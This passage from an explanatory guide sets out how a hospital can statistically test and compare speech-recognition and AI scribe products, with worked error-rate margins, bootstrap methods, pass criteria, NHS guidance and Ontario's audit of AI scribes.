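The hospital scores one person's transcript against the other's as if it were a system's output. If each person gets 2% of the words wrong and they rarely make the same mistake, they will disagree on about 4% of the words. This disagreement is a rough floor for the test, because a system with a WER of 4% against either person's transcript may be making no more mistakes than the people are. *For the record*, a review of dictation tools in dentistry and other healthcare, puts the usual WER of professional transcribers at about 6%.

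A third person listens to the passages where the two transcripts differ and decides what was said. The final reference should then have fewer errors than either transcript, but it will still contain any drug name that both people misheard in the same way. A pharmacist could check the names and doses.

Recognizers can help find the remaining mistakes in the reference. As Lebryk and colleagues did with VoxPopuli, the hospital can flag the places where several models make the same correction to the reference, then have someone listen again to each one. It should use models it isn't considering buying. A person should make the final decision, because all the models may share a mistake.

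### Fixing the scoring rules and settings

The hospital chooses its text normalization rules before it sees any output from A or B. If staff adjust the rules while looking at the results, they will tend to ignore the differences they notice, which may come mostly from one system.

General rules for standardizing text before scoring can hide serious medical errors. A rule that removes every full stop turns both "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" into "15 mg", so a transcript with ten times the spoken dose would count as correct. Staff can check for this by writing a few dozen pairs of phrases, some that should match and some that shouldn't, and running the rules on them.

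The hospital then tests the exact version of each product that it would use, with the same microphones, phone app, language setting and list of drug names. The list should come from the hospital's pharmacy, because a list made from the test transcripts would contain only the right answers. If a supplier wants to adjust its product first, the hospital should give it recordings that are not in the test.

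Cutting the recordings into sentences would also make the test too easy. Szymański and colleagues gave each recognizer five-minute stretches of audio, so the software had to detect where the speech was. On two public sets of phone calls, the commercial recognizers made nearly twice as many errors as the best published systems. The published systems usually received audio already cut into sentences, but their language models had also been trained on similar calls, so the difference can't come from the cutting alone.

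If a product returns an empty transcript, every word in the recording counts as deleted. Leaving out failed recordings would reward the less reliable product. Running a sample of the recordings twice can show whether a system gives different transcripts each time, as some do.

### How precise a result is

Suppose a system gets 10% of 10,000 words wrong. If each word were an independent trial, the 95% margin of error would be

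margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate and n the number of words. This gives 1.96 · √(0.1 · 0.9 / 10,000), or about 0.6 percentage points either way.

But errors cluster. A recording with a bad phone connection may have dozens, while a clear one has none, so a second word from the same recording adds less information than a word from a new one. The design effect measures how much this clustering matters:

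design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of words per recording, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same recording. ρ is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the words in each recording are either all correct or all wrong.

If the 10,000 words come from 50 recordings of 200 words each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 · 0.05 = 10.95. The test is then as informative as about 913 independent words (10,000 / 10.95). The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which brings it to about 1.9 points.

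The table gives the margin for other ways of collecting the words, still with a WER of 10% and ρ of 0.05.

| Recordings | Words in each | Total words | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | ±1.9 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | ±1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±1.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | ±1.4 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | ±1.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | ±1.0 |

Doubling the number of recordings reduces the margin by more than a quarter, while doubling their length hardly changes it. With 50 recordings, the margin would stay near 1.9 points however long each one was.

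When dictations are long, the hospital could save work by having people transcribe only a short passage from each. It would still run the system on whole recordings, so that it doesn't miss failures that appear only in long audio. It should choose the passages at random, since a system may do worse toward the end of a recording.

### Resampling recordings or speakers

The formula needs a value for ρ, which the hospital doesn't know. It also treats WER as a share of words, which is not quite right because of insertions. The bootstrap avoids both problems by using the variation between the recordings themselves:

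1. List the number of errors and the number of reference words for each recording.
2. Draw 300 recordings at random from the 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Add up the errors in the drawn recordings and divide by their total words.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the 95% interval.

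Bisani and Ney proposed this method for speech recognition in 2004, resampling individual utterances. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, showed that its confidence intervals are unreliable when errors in different utterances are related, for example because they come from the same speaker. In their simulations, 3,000 utterances came in groups of 30. Only 78% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems when the correlation between utterances in a group was 0.05, and only 41% did when it was 0.4.

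Drawing whole groups fixed this, and about 95% of the intervals then contained the true difference. Liu and Peng also compared two recognizers on recorded meetings, and the newer one's WER was 1.80 points lower. Drawing utterances gave an interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points, and drawing everything that one speaker said in one meeting gave 1.51 to 2.09. The newer recognizer is clearly better either way. But if the difference had been 0.2 points, with intervals of the same width, only the interval from drawing utterances would have excluded zero.

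The hospital has five recordings from each doctor, so it should draw doctors and keep all five recordings from each one. It should do this separately within each department, because it fixed the number of doctors from each in advance. The method needs a reasonable number of doctors. If only four have a particular accent, no calculation will give a trustworthy interval for that group.

### Comparing two systems on the same audio

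Testing A and B on the same recordings compares them much more precisely than testing them on separate ones. The table shows made-up results for five recordings of 200 words.

| Recording | Errors by A | Errors by B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| WER | 9.0% | 8.0% | 1.0 points |

A's WER ranges from 4% to 20%, so five recordings give only a rough estimate of its true average. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average, is 2.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the two systems is only 0.3 points, because recording 3 was hard for both and taking the difference removes most of that shared difficulty.

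Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, presented two tests for this situation. McNemar's test looks at the words that exactly one system got wrong. It requires independent errors, so it is most appropriate for isolated words. For connected speech, they recommend a matched-pairs test, which compares the number of errors in each segment:

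z = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference per segment, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of segments. With many segments, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. The hospital can treat all the recordings from one doctor as one segment.

The bootstrap can also compare two systems, as long as each draw uses the same doctors for both. If system B has fewer errors in 990 of 1,000 draws, its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

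If the hospital compares more than two products, the winner's score probably overstates its performance a little, because the best of several similar products wins partly by luck. The hospital could hold back some recordings and test only the winner on them.

### Checks without transcripts

Transcription is the most expensive part of the test, so testers may want to replace it with automatic error estimates. One method is to run several recognizers on the same audio and measure how much they disagree. Another is to use a model trained to predict WER from the recording, the recognizer's transcript or both.

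The estimator of Waheed and colleagues combines these ideas. On mock medical consultations, it underestimated the WER of all seven Whisper models by 3.4 to 6.7 points and overestimated the WER of all seven wav2vec 2.0 models by 1.7 to 2.8 points. These estimates would mislead a buyer comparing the two families by unfairly favoring Whisper. A fixed correction wouldn't help, because the estimate for Whisper large-v3 was 6.7 points too low on the consultations but 9.2 points too high on simulated air traffic control.

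Other estimators also lose accuracy on unfamiliar recordings. Park, Chen and Hain (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, note that earlier estimators were tied to one recognizer and one domain. They trained theirs on simulated recognizer mistakes instead, and its error on unfamiliar phone conversations was about 18% lower than that of earlier estimators. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) tested a later estimator, Fe-WER, for sorting recordings by how reliable their transcripts would be. Fe-WER's accuracy fell by about 5 points on new kinds of audio. A predictor that used the internal features of an audio language model did better, putting about 80% of the new recordings in the right class. Measures of sound quality did much worse.

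An error of that size would be serious when approving a product. Even with a perfect WER estimate, the hospital wouldn't know whether the errors were in commas or in doses.

#### Choosing what to transcribe

Automatic estimates are more useful for deciding which recordings people should transcribe. If an estimate is wrong, the hospital wastes some effort but still gets a fair result, provided that it chooses recordings at random within each group and weights the groups correctly.

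Suppose the hospital has 1,000 dictations of similar length. On 800 of them the recognizers mostly agree, and on 200 they often differ. The hospital transcribes 50 from each group and finds a WER of 4% in the first and 20% in the second. The plain average is 12%, but the WER for all the dictations is 0.8 · 4% + 0.2 · 20% = 7.2%.

Pylkkönen, Drugman and Bisani, in *Optimizing Speech Recognition Evaluation Using Stratified Sampling*, tested this approach on about 90,000 German voice searches. They grouped the recordings by how confident the recognizer was, then took more from the groups where errors varied most:

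nᵢ = n · Nᵢsᵢ / Σ Nⱼsⱼ

Here n is the total number of recordings to transcribe, nᵢ the number to take from group i, Nᵢ the size of that group and sᵢ the standard deviation of errors within it. To estimate the share of searches with any error, this sampling method needed about 30% fewer transcripts than purely random sampling for the same precision.

Grouping recordings by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) didn't help, because most errors occurred in recordings with ordinary noise levels. The hospital still needs enough noisy recordings to report a separate result for them.

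If the hospital just wants to know which of two products makes fewer errors, people need to transcribe only the recordings for which the products' transcripts differ after normalization. When the transcripts match, both products have made the same number of errors, whatever the speaker said. But this comparison can't show whether either product is good enough, because it leaves out any errors in the matching transcripts.

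### Setting pass criteria

The hospital writes down its error limits before running the test, with separate limits for each department and for the most serious errors. Overall accuracy can't replace these limits, because Zhong and Bezzam found that two systems with nearly the same WER can differ widely in their accuracy on exact values.

The limits should apply to the upper end of the 95% interval. Otherwise a system could pass by getting a lucky score on a small test. The limits and results in the next table are made up, and the WER margins come from the formula above.

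| Measure | Limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER in clinics | 8% | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 1.1 |
| WER on wards | 12% | 7.0 ± 1.2 | 9.0 ± 1.3 |
| WER in the emergency department | 12% | 12.0 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 1.3 |
| Doses transcribed wrongly | 2% | 15 of 600 | 3 of 600 |
| Recordings with harmful invented text | 1% | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Systems A and B both average 8.0% WER across the three departments. If clinics supply 60% of the hospital's dictation, wards 30% and the emergency department 10%, A has the lower overall WER, at 6.3% compared with 7.2% for B. But A fails in the emergency department and got 2.5% of doses wrong. B passes every test and got 0.5% of doses wrong. If B's dose errors are independent, its true rate is unlikely to be above 1.5%.

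A system that invents no text in a test may still do so in use. If an error occurs in none of n independent recordings, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 3/n. This bound is 1% for 300 recordings, which just meets the limit, and 6% for 50 recordings.

A system can also have a good average and still fail completely on a few recordings, so the hospital might add a limit for the worst tenth of recordings, similar to the one WildASR suggests. It also needs a test with no speech, since doctors will sometimes leave the microphone on. But if the hospital sets 20 limits, each with a wide margin of error, even a good product will probably miss one by chance.

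A model that fails a criterion can still be approved for narrower use. If B had failed only in the emergency department, the hospital could have used it in other departments, or tried better microphones in the emergency department and repeated the test there.

### A trial alongside the existing process

The test measures how accurate the transcripts are but not what doctors do with them. The hospital therefore runs B with a few teams for a few months while its existing typing service continues. At first, the typists' version goes into the patient's record, and staff compare B's transcripts with it.

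Once doctors rely on B, the most important figure is the number of errors that remain after they have checked the text. A system that makes few errors could leave more of them in the record than a less accurate one if doctors come to trust it and stop reading carefully. Staff measure the remaining errors by comparing a random sample of saved notes with the recordings.

The trial should also record how long correction takes and which doctors stop using the system. Trials tend to publicize time saved. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* describes a pilot at nine London sites that reported a 51.7% reduction in documentation time. That saving is valuable, but part of it could come from doctors checking less.

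### Retesting

A supplier may replace the model behind its product several times a year, so the hospital keeps its 300 recordings and runs them through every new version. Because the old and new versions transcribe the same audio, the paired comparison can detect fairly small changes. A version with a lower WER can still make more errors on doses, so the hospital applies all its criteria again.

The audio can change too. New phones, a new ward or newly hired doctors may bring recordings unlike those in the test set. The hospital should add some new recordings every year, which also protects the test if a supplier has trained on the old ones.

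Between tests, the hospital can track measures that require no manual transcription, such as the share of words that doctors change before saving a note or how often B and another recognizer disagree. If one of these rises suddenly, the hospital has reason to transcribe a new sample.

This testing works only if the supplier gives notice of changes. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, tells hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and deal with problems, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

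### NHS England's guidance

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version (July 2026), covers software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. It asks each organization to:

- appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards
- define its own measures of accuracy, reliability and uptime
- confirm that the product works for staff and patients with different accents
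- teach users that the position of the microphone can affect results
- limit any pilot to four months
- collect and analyze its own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

The guidance suggests 99.9% uptime but lets each organization set its own accuracy limits. It also doesn't specify how many recordings a test needs, so a hospital could follow every step and still approve a product after trying it on a few consultations.

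The national supplier registry does not replace a local test. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face to face care* (2026) announced the registry, which lists 19 suppliers that certify their own compliance. NHS England checks that their submissions are complete but does not endorse the products.

A product's legal status doesn't show how accurate it is either. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), software that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The same software counts as a medical device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that this leaves too much responsibility with individual clinicians and hospitals.

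### Ontario's test of 20 AI scribes

Ontario, Canada, tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the process. Evaluators gave each of the 20 approved suppliers' products two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that 9 products invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details. Every product had a problem in at least one conversation.

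Testing a product on two conversations can show that it fails, but two are too few to show that it is reliable. A scribe that invents something in half of all conversations has a one-in-four chance of inventing nothing in two. The 11 products that invented nothing may therefore be little better than the other 9.

The scoring made matters worse because the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a supplier's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A supplier could therefore get no points for accuracy and still score 96%. A separate minimum for accuracy would have prevented this.

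The responsible minister replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in real appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Errors found before adoption always occur in testing, and the province approved the products anyway. The consultant Will Falk makes a stronger objection, reported in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), that the evaluation took place several years ago and newer systems are better. But if the products have changed that much, the evaluation is also poor evidence that the current versions are safe, and Ontario would need to test them again.
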